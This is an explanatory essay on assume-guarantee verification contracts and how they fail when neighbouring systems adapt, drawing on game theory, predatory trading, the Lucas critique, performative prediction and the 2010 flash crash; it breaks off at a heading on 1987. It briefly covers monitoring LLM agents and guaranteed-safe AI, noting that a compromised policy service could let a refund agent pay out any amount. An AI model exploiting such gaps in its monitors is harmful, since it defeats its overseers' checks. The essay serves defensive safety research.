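# Verified systems with strategic and adaptive neighbours

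## What an assume-guarantee contract promises

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and aircraft controllers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core) with a proof of correctness. The kernel withstood sustained attack by red teams (testers who play the attacker) on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

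Every such proof assumes something about the system's environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a digital circuit designed to take a 0 or a 1 on each input line. If a line carries a voltage of one half instead, the circuit's output isn't guaranteed to be correct. Any component will fail in a hostile enough environment, so a useful specification has to rule some environments out.

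Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way of doing that. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts that Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy introduced a version for distributed systems, and that Amir Pnueli carried the idea into temporal logic, a language for statements about what always or eventually happens. Designers of embedded systems later turned it into a contract that one firm can give another. A car maker can specify a subsystem, have a supplier build it, and know in advance that the delivered part will fit the whole.

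The method developed in engineering, where a component is surrounded mostly by other components with fixed behaviour. It is now being extended to systems whose surroundings include traders, attackers and other AI systems, which may change their behaviour once the component is in place.

### The definitions

A *component* is a system with a proof that its behaviour meets a specification. A *neighbour* is any system or person that exchanges inputs and outputs with the component but is not covered by the proof. A *trace* is a complete record of those inputs and outputs over time. For a program that sells something once a minute for ten minutes, a trace is a list of ten orders and ten prices.

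*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines components, properties and contracts using sets of traces. A component M is the set of all traces that can occur when it runs, whatever its neighbours do. A property is the set of traces that meet some criterion. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair of properties (A, G). The assumption A contains the traces on which the surroundings behave as required, and the guarantee G contains the traces on which the outcome is acceptable.

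- An environment E is valid when E ⊆ A, so that every trace it can produce lies inside the assumption.
- A component M satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, so that whenever the assumption holds on one of its traces, the guarantee holds there too.

Incer and his co-authors state the condition on M slightly differently, requiring that M joined to any valid environment produce only traces in G. Joining two systems keeps only the traces that both can take part in, so this amounts to M ∩ E ⊆ G for every E ⊆ A. The largest such E is A itself, so checking A covers all the others.

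The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G allows a component to do anything on traces outside A. This is easier to see in the equivalent form M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces that break the assumption. The *verified domain*, the set of conditions under which the proof about the component holds, is therefore limited to A. If A is empty, every component satisfies the contract and the proof is worthless.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the same definitions to agents in which a language model calls external tools. The trace is the sequence of tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If an attacker took over the policy service, the agent could pay out any amount and still satisfy its contract.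 The paper's tool therefore monitors the assumption as well as the guarantee. It blocks an action that permanently violates either one and records which of the two failed, but this helps only if the failure is visible in the trace.

### A verified seller

A trading program has to sell ten equal lots of some asset, one a minute. The price before it starts is p₀, and lot k sells at price pₖ, which includes that lot's own impact on the price. The contract is as follows.

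- **A:** pₖ ≥ 0.998 × pₖ₋₁ for every k from 1 to 10. Each lot lowers the price by at most 0.2%.
- **G:** p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≥ 0.98 × 10p₀. The proceeds reach at least 98% of the starting value.

The proof takes two lines. Applying A repeatedly gives pₖ ≥ 0.998ᵏ × p₀. Adding up the ten terms gives

0.998 + 0.998² + … + 0.998¹⁰ = 0.998 × (1 − 0.998¹⁰) / 0.002 ≈ 9.891,

and a tenth of that is 98.9%. If the holding is worth $1,000,000 at the start, the first lot brings in at least $99,800 and the tenth at least $98,018. The total is at least $989,066, comfortably above the $980,000 that G requires. There is even some room for error in A, since an impact of 0.36% a lot would still leave the proceeds just above 98%.

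The set M for this seller contains every trace with one sale in each of ten minutes, at any prices. Some of those traces include a crash in minute three, which puts them outside A, so the proof does not apply to them. A bounds the whole fall in price from one sale to the next, whether the seller's own order or somebody else's causes it. The seller's programmers control its orders but not the price at which other people will buy, and A is largely a statement about those people.

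### When each guarantee supplies the other's assumption

Sometimes the neighbour is also a verified component, and its guarantee can justify the assumption made about it. Suppose M₁ satisfies (A₁, G₁), M₂ satisfies (A₂, G₂), and each guarantee implies the other component's assumption, so G₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ A₁. The circular rule is the inference that the two components together satisfy both guarantees with no remaining assumptions. It is sound only for some properties.

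Abadi and Lamport give an example with two processes. One holds a variable c and keeps copying d into it; the other holds d and keeps copying c into it. Both variables start at 0. If the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0", each process keeps its guarantee if the other does, and both variables do stay at 0 when the processes run together. If the guarantees are instead "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1", each process still meets its contract, because it would copy a 1 from the other's variable into its own. But when the processes run together, they only ever copy zeros, so neither variable becomes 1.

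"Always 0" is a *safety property*: any trace that breaks it does so at a definite instant. For both guarantees to fail, one has to fail first, or both at the same moment. Up to that moment every assumption was intact, so whichever component slipped broke its guarantee while its assumption still held, and its contract forbids that. The argument is an induction over time, which *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces back to Misra and Chandy in 1981:

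1. At the start, both outputs satisfy their guarantees.
2. Suppose both guarantees have held through step n. Each implies the other's assumption, so both assumptions have held through step n as well.
3. Each component therefore keeps its guarantee through step n + 1.

No finite sequence of zeros violates "eventually 1", so no component is the first to violate it, and the induction does not apply. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

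Step 3 needs a slightly stronger condition than M ∩ A ⊆ G. That condition allows a component to break its guarantee at step 5 if the environment breaks the assumption at step 9, because the whole trace then lies outside A. Abadi and Lamport rule this out by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. A component that satisfies M ∩ A ⊆ G normally meets this stricter requirement too if its output at each step depends only on earlier inputs. If it broke G at step 5 while A still held, the environment could keep satisfying A from then on, and the resulting trace would be in M ∩ A but outside G.

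For a machine with internal states, the engineer only has to check a single step. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) have the engineer choose a set of safe states, then prove that the next state is safe whenever the current state is safe and the input meets the assumption, and that every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee. To wire several such machines together, the engineer must also prove that the machines' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about the outside, imply each machine's assumption.

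The general formula for composing contracts has the same gap in another form. Each guarantee is first enlarged to Gᵢ ∪ ¬Aᵢ, which doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. The composite contract then has the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where Gᵢ now denotes the enlarged guarantee. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes this as the strongest contract that holds for a system whose parts each meet their own. In the circular case, where the original guarantees were G₁ = A₂ and G₂ = A₁, the composite assumption simplifies to A₁ ∪ A₂, so at least one of the two assumptions must hold. This leaves out the case in which both fail, as they do when the two copying processes have c and d stuck at 0. Induction over time rules that case out for safety properties, but something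 else has to rule it out for "eventually" properties.

There are several ways to deal with this circularity. Pnueli used induction over a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, Eugene Stark gave a rule for guarantees whose dependencies do not form a circle, and Kenneth McMillan found a rule that permits circles. Later work often restricts itself to GR(1), specifications of the form "if these events keep recurring, those events keep recurring". *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) instead removes the circle by making the guarantees unconditional, so that neither rests on an assumption. In its example, two factory robots fetch material from the same cell, and if one parks there for good, the other can never do its job. Each robot must be able to keep its guarantee ("I will always eventually leave the cell") whatever the other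 does, and only its private task may depend on the other's cooperation.

Software tools tend to be more restrictive. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that combines contracts but rejects any pair of components whose assumptions each depend on the other's outputs. This limit is reasonable for a design tool, but it excludes many systems. A component that trades in a market, for example, is usually in such a loop, because its orders move prices and those prices affect its later orders.

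### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the more ambitious proposals in AI safety, and it depends on joining proofs in this way. It proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee made from three ingredients. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. An accurate model of everything is not a near-term prospect, so in practice engineers would have to work in bounded domains, such as a data centre or the control loop of a power grid. They would model the domain, prove a component safe inside it, and write down what they assume about the systems outside it. If a neighbouring system is also verified,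 its guarantee can discharge the assumption about it.

Dalrymple and his co-authors describe the corresponding proof method, which splits the top-level obligation into smaller obligations on the parts, with interface contracts between them. They note that many AI components have no formal specification, so somebody has to infer the contracts before anyone can use them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes building systems out of smaller verified components, from the hardware up, among its research directions. Ammann wants organisations to be able to share proofs, so that one team can build on another's verified component without redoing the work.

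Even a system built entirely from verified parts has some unverified neighbour, often a person. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*, meaning that the world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside that set. They also want a self-driving car to carry monitors that check its assumptions on the road and hand over to a backup system if an assumption fails. They concede that a system can change its own surroundings. A million safe test miles are good evidence about a car's failure rate, but much weaker evidence if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

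### Neighbours who choose

A fixed list of road conditions does not capture how those drivers respond to the car. Game theory has terms for this. A *strategy* specifies what a player does in every situation, including those that never arise. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the most it can get against the others' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

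Two hypothetical funds, North and South, hold the same asset and both need to sell it. Each can sell slowly or fast. The table shows the percentage of its starting value that each fund recovers, with North's figure first. The numbers are invented.

| | South sells slowly | South sells fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North sells slowly** | 99, 99 | 96, 99.5 |
| **North sells fast** | 99.5, 96 | 97, 97 |

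North recovers more by selling fast, whether South sells slowly (99.5% instead of 99%) or fast (97% instead of 96%). The same holds for South. The only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each fund recovers 97%, although each would have recovered 99% if both had sold slowly. A guarantee of 98% would hold in the top left cell but fail at the equilibrium.

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the payoffs in every cell add up to the same total. The funds' game is not zero-sum, since its totals run from 194 to 198. Zero-sum games are the natural model of a pure adversary, a neighbour whose only interest is making the component do badly. Most neighbours have other interests, which sometimes conflict with the component's. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players can choose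 their actions at random.

An *adaptive neighbour* is one whose strategy changes with the component's strategy, whether by reaction, learning or calculation. Contracts handle such neighbours badly because an assumption is a set of traces. Past traces record only what the neighbours did against the systems they faced, but a strategy also includes what they would do against a different system. The 0.2% in the seller's contract could come from careful measurement of past trades and still be wrong once another trader works out that the best response to ten orders at known times is to sell first.

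## Why an assumption can fail when the neighbour adapts

The seller's contract rests on a measurement of how other traders behave. The argument that such a measurement can mislead has three premises.

1. The proof covers the component only if the environment E is valid, meaning E ⊆ A.
2. The designers arrived at A by observing or modelling the neighbours while an earlier component M₀ was running, or before there was any component at all.
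3. What the neighbours do depends on the component. Write E(M) for the set of traces they can produce when M is in place.

The evidence therefore supports at most E(M₀) ⊆ A. To use the proof about a new component M₁, the designers need E(M₁) ⊆ A, which doesn't follow. The theorem M₁ ∩ A ⊆ G still holds after the neighbours adapt, so rechecking its proof will not turn up a mistake, but the theorem is about traces that no longer occur.

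One possible reply is that E should not depend on M, because Incer and colleagues define an environment as a fixed set of traces, which ought to include everything the neighbours might do against any component. That closes the logical gap, but it makes A much harder to establish, because the designers would have to know how the neighbours treat components that nobody has built yet. In most engineering the problem never comes up, because premise 3 is false. A temperature sensor, for example, has the same error whichever controller reads it.

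### How the seller loses its guarantee

Suppose the firm measured the 0.2% during a year in which its staff sold by hand at irregular times. It then deploys the verified program, which sells one lot a minute. Other traders spot the pattern, sell ahead of the program's orders and buy back after the tenth lot. The price now falls by 1% from one lot to the next, instead of 0.2%. With 0.99 in place of 0.998, the sum in the seller's proof drops from 9.891 to about 9.466, so the ten lots bring in about 94.7% of the starting value. The program places every order as specified, but a holding of $1,000,000 brings in $946,617, some $33,000 less than G requires.

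Other traders will sell alongside a trader who is forced to sell only if it pays. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, worked out when it does. In their numerical example, two large traders each hold 8 shares at a price of 116, and each share sold lowers the price by 1. One trader is in financial trouble and has to sell everything. If it sold alone, the price would fall to 108 and it would receive 896, an average of 112 a share. But the other trader knows about the sale and sells its own 8 shares at the same time. The price falls to 100, the troubled trader gets only 864, and the other then buys its shares back for less than it sold them for. The second trader gains 32 compared with keeping its shares, and the first loses the same amount.

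The price now falls by 2 instead of 1 for each share the troubled trader sells. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn that estimates of selling costs based on normal conditions can therefore be too low. The same doubling would increase the verified seller's price drop from 0.2% to 0.4% per lot, just above the 0.36% it can absorb.

Adaptation can also help the seller. If the other traders have plenty of unused buying capacity, they compete for the shares and start buying immediately. Announcing the sale in advance (sunshine trading) then gets a better price than selling in secret. The record of M₀'s trades doesn't show which of these responses M₁ will meet.

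### Reacting to orders and reacting to rules

An ordinary contract can describe some kinds of adaptation. If traders respond to the seller's orders, both the orders and the response appear in the trace, so the designers can write the response into A. They might assume that the price falls by at most 0.2% per lot until the program has sold for three consecutive minutes, and by at most 1% per lot after that. Under this assumption, the ten lots provably raise at least about 96.7%, so the firm would learn before deployment that it could not guarantee 98%.

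Traders can also react to what the program *would* do. For example, two sellers might both sell one lot a minute while the price stays above 97% of p₀. If the price falls to 97%, the first stops and waits for it to recover, while the second has a forced-sale rule and sells everything it has left at once. Under the original assumption A, the price never drops below 98.02% of p₀, so neither rule is ever triggered. The two sellers therefore have identical traces inside A, and ordinary trading data can't distinguish them. M ∩ A is the same set for both, so either both satisfy the contract or neither does.

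An attacker who knows the rules can easily tell them apart. Suppose p₀ is 100, each lot sold lowers the price by 0.2, each lot bought raises it by 0.2, and the price moves smoothly during each trade. Before the first order, the attacker borrows 15 lots and sells them, which lowers the price from 100 to 97 and brings in an average of 98.5 per lot.

- The first seller pauses. The attacker has to buy back while the price climbs from 97 to 100, again at 98.5 on average, and ends up with nothing except the trading costs.
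- The second seller dumps its ten lots, taking the price down to 95 and recovering only 96%. The attacker buys back between 95 and 98, at 96.5 on average, and keeps 2% of $1.5 million, or $30,000.

In both cases the attacker has to decide before the program has issued any orders, so the decision can't be a response to anything in the trace. A trace assumption can allow or exclude the attack, but it can't express that the attack happens to one of these sellers and not the other.

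Forced-sale rules of this kind are common. Brunnermeier and Pedersen model a trader who must liquidate once their wealth falls to a threshold, and show that other traders can profit by pushing the trader's wealth down to that level. They interpret the stock-market crash of 1987 partly this way, since some institutions followed strategies that required them to sell as prices fell, and others sold ahead of them. They advise keeping risk rules confidential and flexible. This advice is awkward for verification, because a published specification may contain the rule an attacker is looking for.

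The neighbour's behaviour can depend even more directly on the component's strategy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent they interact with. In one example, the environment works out what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if the agent's real action was the same and −1 if it wasn't. Two agents can therefore take the same actions after the same history and receive different rewards.

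*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this problem by extending contracts to *hyperproperties*, which are sets of components instead of sets of traces. The standard example is the requirement that a secret input must not affect a system's output. Detecting a violation requires comparing two traces with different secrets. A hypercontract could similarly rule out every seller that speeds up as the price falls, even if the price never falls in practice. But the designers still fix the set of permitted environments before they choose the component, so the contract still doesn't capture how E depends on M. They could instead treat the program's text as its first output, which would put the strategy into the trace. The assumption A would then have to specify how the neighbours respond to every program that somebody might publish.

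### Telling adaptation from drift and faults

A recovery of 94.7% doesn't by itself show that anyone has adapted. The engineers can first check whether the recorded trace lies in A. If it does, the component is at fault, perhaps because the running code differs from the verified design. If the trace lies outside A, the neighbours broke the assumption, but they may have had reasons unrelated to the seller, such as a holiday that kept buyers away. The repair depends on the cause. Engineers can correct faulty code or measure again after a lasting change in the market. But if the neighbours are reacting to the program, changing it will change their behaviour again.

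Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* for models that make predictions on a stream of data. They call a change that the deployed model causes *performative drift* and any other change *intrinsic drift*. Standard drift detectors can't separate the two, so the researchers proposed an experiment that replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned in a fixed, checkerboard-like pattern, then swaps the pattern at intervals. If cases of one kind become more common only while they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. On simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected more of the feedback with longer intervals, and it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs.

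The seller's engineers could toss a coin each morning to choose between the one-minute schedule and an irregular one. A larger price impact only on the one-minute days would suggest that traders are reacting to the orders. The experiment would not detect traders who react to a rule that both schedules share, such as a forced sale at 97%, since they would behave the same on both kinds of day. Where experiments are too expensive, the data may still help identify the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) found in simulations that changes with different causes leave different patterns in the data.

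### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the E(M) problem half a century ago, with a government in the place of the component. Governments were using statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the fitted numbers describe choices people made under the old policies. He wrote the usual model as

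yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε a random shock, and θ the numbers that economists estimate, such as how much people spend out of an extra dollar. The standard method varied x and held θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule for setting x. People plan around the rule they expect, so a change of rule changes θ too. For the seller, λ corresponds to the selling program and θ to the 0.2%.

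Lucas used an investment tax credit to show that the error can be large. Earlier estimates assumed that firms expected any tax change to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to bring its purchases forward. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent credit that never lasts would raise firms' desired capital about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about 4.5.

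Forecasters kept adjusting θ to fit their recent errors, which made their short-term predictions accurate and hid the problem. Lucas accepted that some of the movement in θ was random, such as the part caused by changes in technology. But the part caused by people adapting was systematic, and a good forecasting record under one rule was no evidence of how well a model would forecast under the next.

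His remedy was to estimate the function θ(λ) itself, which he thought possible only for stable rules that people understand. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond have to tell them the rule. This conflicts with the advice of Brunnermeier and Pedersen. If a firm publishes its selling rule, other traders' response becomes easier to predict, but it may also become worse for the firm if some of them are predators.

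In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about how developers test AI systems. They describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is a distribution of test interactions and μ turns the system's behaviour into a score. An evaluation is static if D stays the same whatever policy π is being tested, as with a fixed benchmark. It is dynamic if the other parties in the test adapt to π, so that the distribution becomes D_π. The system will face D_π after deployment, and adding more varied tasks to a static evaluation doesn't close the gap between D and D_π, because even a much broader D doesn't depend on π. They imagine an evening in 2027 when rival booking agents make phantom reservations and restaurants' systems overbook in response. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every agent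 does well on its own objective. They also cite real cases, including the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices briefly collapsed.

Trivedi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the harder a system exploits past regularities, the faster others adapt and make those regularities obsolete. Their support for this is mostly qualitative, and sunshine trading seems to be an exception. They argue that developers can't simply model the adaptation, because there are no data on how people respond to a system nobody has deployed, and people may also respond to being modelled. These are good reasons to distrust a forecast based on past data alone, but they don't rule out assumptions with some other basis, such as the neighbours' incentives. Dynamic evaluation needs such assumptions too, since its designers must decide how the simulated parties learn and which equilibrium the score refers to.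 Trivedi and colleagues concede that no existing method meets all their requirements.

### Weakening the assumption or measuring it again

An engineer might respond by weakening A. If the contract allows price falls of 1% per lot, the assumption is true again, but the proof then guarantees only about 94.7%. Any assumption weak enough to be true is too weak to prove G. If the contract allowed any price at all, no seller could guarantee anything, and the specification would be what engineers call unrealizable. Weakening A works when the firm can accept the lower figure and leaves the program alone. If the firm rewrites the program to recover the lost 3%, it has a new M, and E(M) may change again.

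The other natural answer is to keep measuring the fall and rewriting the program to match. Suppose that designers who expect a fall of *a* per cent a lot write a program that sells more slowly and irregularly the larger *a* is, and that the neighbours then produce an actual fall of r(a) = 1.2 − a. The designers start with 0.2 and measure 1.0. They rewrite the program for 1.0, the predators lose interest, and the next measurement is 0.2. They return to the first program and measure 1.0 again. Each measurement is accurate, but every second program runs with its assumption broken. A program written for 0.6 would produce a fall of 0.6 and end the cycle, but repeated measurement never reaches that value. If the neighbours react half as strongly, with r(a) = 1.1 − 0.5a, the same start gives 1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, converging on about 0.73.

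Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops for predictive models. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be that model's loss on a data point Z. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

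θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

A stable point is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below 1. In the seller's two loops, the corresponding factors were 1 and ½.

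If the condition fails, there may be no stable point. In one example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes how to avoid this, without restricting D(θ), by drawing the model at random from a suitable mixture. In the example, the model can predict ½ half the time and slightly less the other half. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed prediction would have had a noticeably lower squared error on them.

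An assumption that stays true after deployment can still be too weak. At the stable fall of 0.73% a lot, the seller's ten lots bring in about 96.1%, so A holds but G fails. The theory also assumes that D(θ) never changes, so the same model must produce the same data whenever it is deployed. That assumption fails when neighbours are still learning.

An assumption can also fail before the loop settles. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car driving near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car's planner uses recorded walks to calculate a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that should contain the real path 90% of the time. It then plans a route outside that radius, but the pedestrian reacts to the new route, so the old radius no longer applies. When the planner simply recalculated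 the radius after each round, the share of real paths inside it fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering.

Their own method held the share at 90% throughout. Before each change of plan, it enlarges the radius by β times the size of the change, where β is now the most that the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's plan. They proved that the radius converges if κ < 1/3, where κ is β multiplied by the planner's own sensitivity to the radius. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a test with simulated drones, they used κ = 0.6 and the radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre.

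*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy's choice of actions may depart from that of a known safe policy. It assumes that only the mix of actions changes, which suits neighbours who react to actions but not those who react to the strategy behind them.

The pedestrian method needs a value for β. One plausibly exists for a pedestrian, because walking speed is limited, but a value is much harder to defend for the trader who faced the two sellers. Those sellers differed only in one rule that never operates in ordinary trading, and that difference was enough to make a 3% attack on the price worthwhile.

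## Markets as neighbours and the flash crash

A market can break a component's assumption even if no trader has studied the component or wants to exploit it. This happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US trading in shares and in futures, named one automated sell order as the main trigger.

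The order was for 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to hedge shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, including in the trade press (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). The selling program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' description quoted in *The Flash Crash* (2017) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

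Nobody had verified this program, but the contract its users relied on was roughly the following.

- **A:** In every minute, the market can absorb sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's volume without a large fall in price.
- **G:** The program sells all 75,000 contracts without a large fall in price.

The program followed its rule and sold the whole amount in about 20 minutes. Its assumption failed because volume is the number of contracts traded, whereas a seller needs *liquidity*, meaning enough people willing to buy near the current price. High volume tends to come with high liquidity on calm days, so past data would have supported the assumption.

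### What happened between 2:32 and 2:51

Liquidity was already thin when the program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. Investors feared a European government default, and by early afternoon the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. The program's early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and rarely hold a position for long. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.

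The same firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, a third of the total volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in those minutes.

Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but their combined holding rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers then came back and the price rose, while the program kept selling until 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its earlier price.

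Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. So many buyers withdrew that some shares traded for a penny, while others traded at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

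These shutdowns resemble the monitors and backup systems that Dalrymple and colleagues want for self-driving cars. A car can usually pull over without making the road more dangerous for others, but a trading firm's backup is to stop trading, which removes liquidity that other firms assumed their programs would have.

### How volume fed the selling

A simple model shows how the program's rule could go wrong. Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons. Each contract the program sells then changes hands h more times among fast traders before it reaches a lasting buyer. If Vₜ is the total volume in minute t,

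Vₜ = B + 0.09 × (1 + h) × Vₜ₋₁.

If volume settles down, it settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + h)).

With no reselling (h = 0), volume is about 1.10B and the program sells 0.10B contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, volume is about 2.17B and the program sells 0.20B, twice as fast, although the number of lasting buyers hasn't changed. Above about ten resales per contract, volume never settles and the program sells more every minute. The real market was more complicated because the fast traders were also reselling contracts that came from other sellers.

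The fund manager had made a similarly large sale within the previous year without such a crash, using both manual and automated execution over five hours. This is the M₀ and M₁ problem from the previous section, because experience with one way of selling was poor evidence about another. The comparison is imperfect, however, because traders were also much more nervous on 6 May.

### The dispute over the cause

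CME Group (2010), the exchange that runs the E-mini market, rejected the suggestion that one hedging order had caused the crash. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the market's low, and more than half of its selling took place while the market was rising. The exchange also described the order as a legitimate hedge that adapted to liquidity by following volume, but this relies on the assumption in question, that an order that follows volume adapts to liquidity.

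The program's rule would produce the 5% figure during a surge in trading volume. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume sells less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles in a minute, the program's share is 4.5%.

Total volume is also misleading here, because it counts a contract again each time the fast traders resell it. Changes in holdings are more informative. According to the regulators' figures in FOW, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, the remaining sales of about 45,000 would have been smaller than the purchases, though some of those buyers presumably came in only because the price had fallen. The program was therefore a large part of the imbalance, but many others were selling too.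 Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Their study isn't fully independent of the official report, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the study.

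The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Both amounts were far below the 75,000 contracts the program had to sell. Traders who moved in and out of positions more slowly bought most of the excess. Some of them were probably buying E-minis and selling the underlying shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

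The researchers also tested whether traders changed their behaviour during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with current and recent price changes. The market makers' pattern changed significantly as prices fell, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change. Still, the result suggests that the high-frequency traders, the most active neighbours, kept the strategy they had followed all week and were facing a much larger order. A designer with the data from 3 to 5 May could have seen that these firms bought only a few thousand contracts before reselling. The designer could then have included that limit in an assumption about traces, instead of assuming that volume means liquidity, which ignores the limit.

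Even before the crash, high-frequency traders behaved differently from traditional market makers, who stand ready to buy when others want to sell. Market makers tended to buy as prices fell, while the high-frequency firms tended to buy as prices rose. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders normally made 34% of the purchases that took up an existing sell offer, but 58% for the last 100 contracts before the best offer price went up. They seem to have been good at buying from slower traders just before a price rise.

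A separate explanation emerged in April 2015, when police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported the CFTC's allegation that he had contributed to the flash crash. CME Group (2015) replied that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market didn't cause the crash, but that it would look at new information. That summary is odd, because the regulators' report identified an order in the futures market as the main trigger.

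Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The plea establishes that he spoofed, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash. The data of Kirilenko and colleagues don't show this either, because they contain only completed trades, and a successful spoof order never trades. Spoofing also complicates the obvious repair to the selling program, which is to have it monitor the orders waiting to buy instead of volume. It would then have detected those orders disappearing, but those are the orders that spoofers fake.

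### Portfolio insurance in 1987

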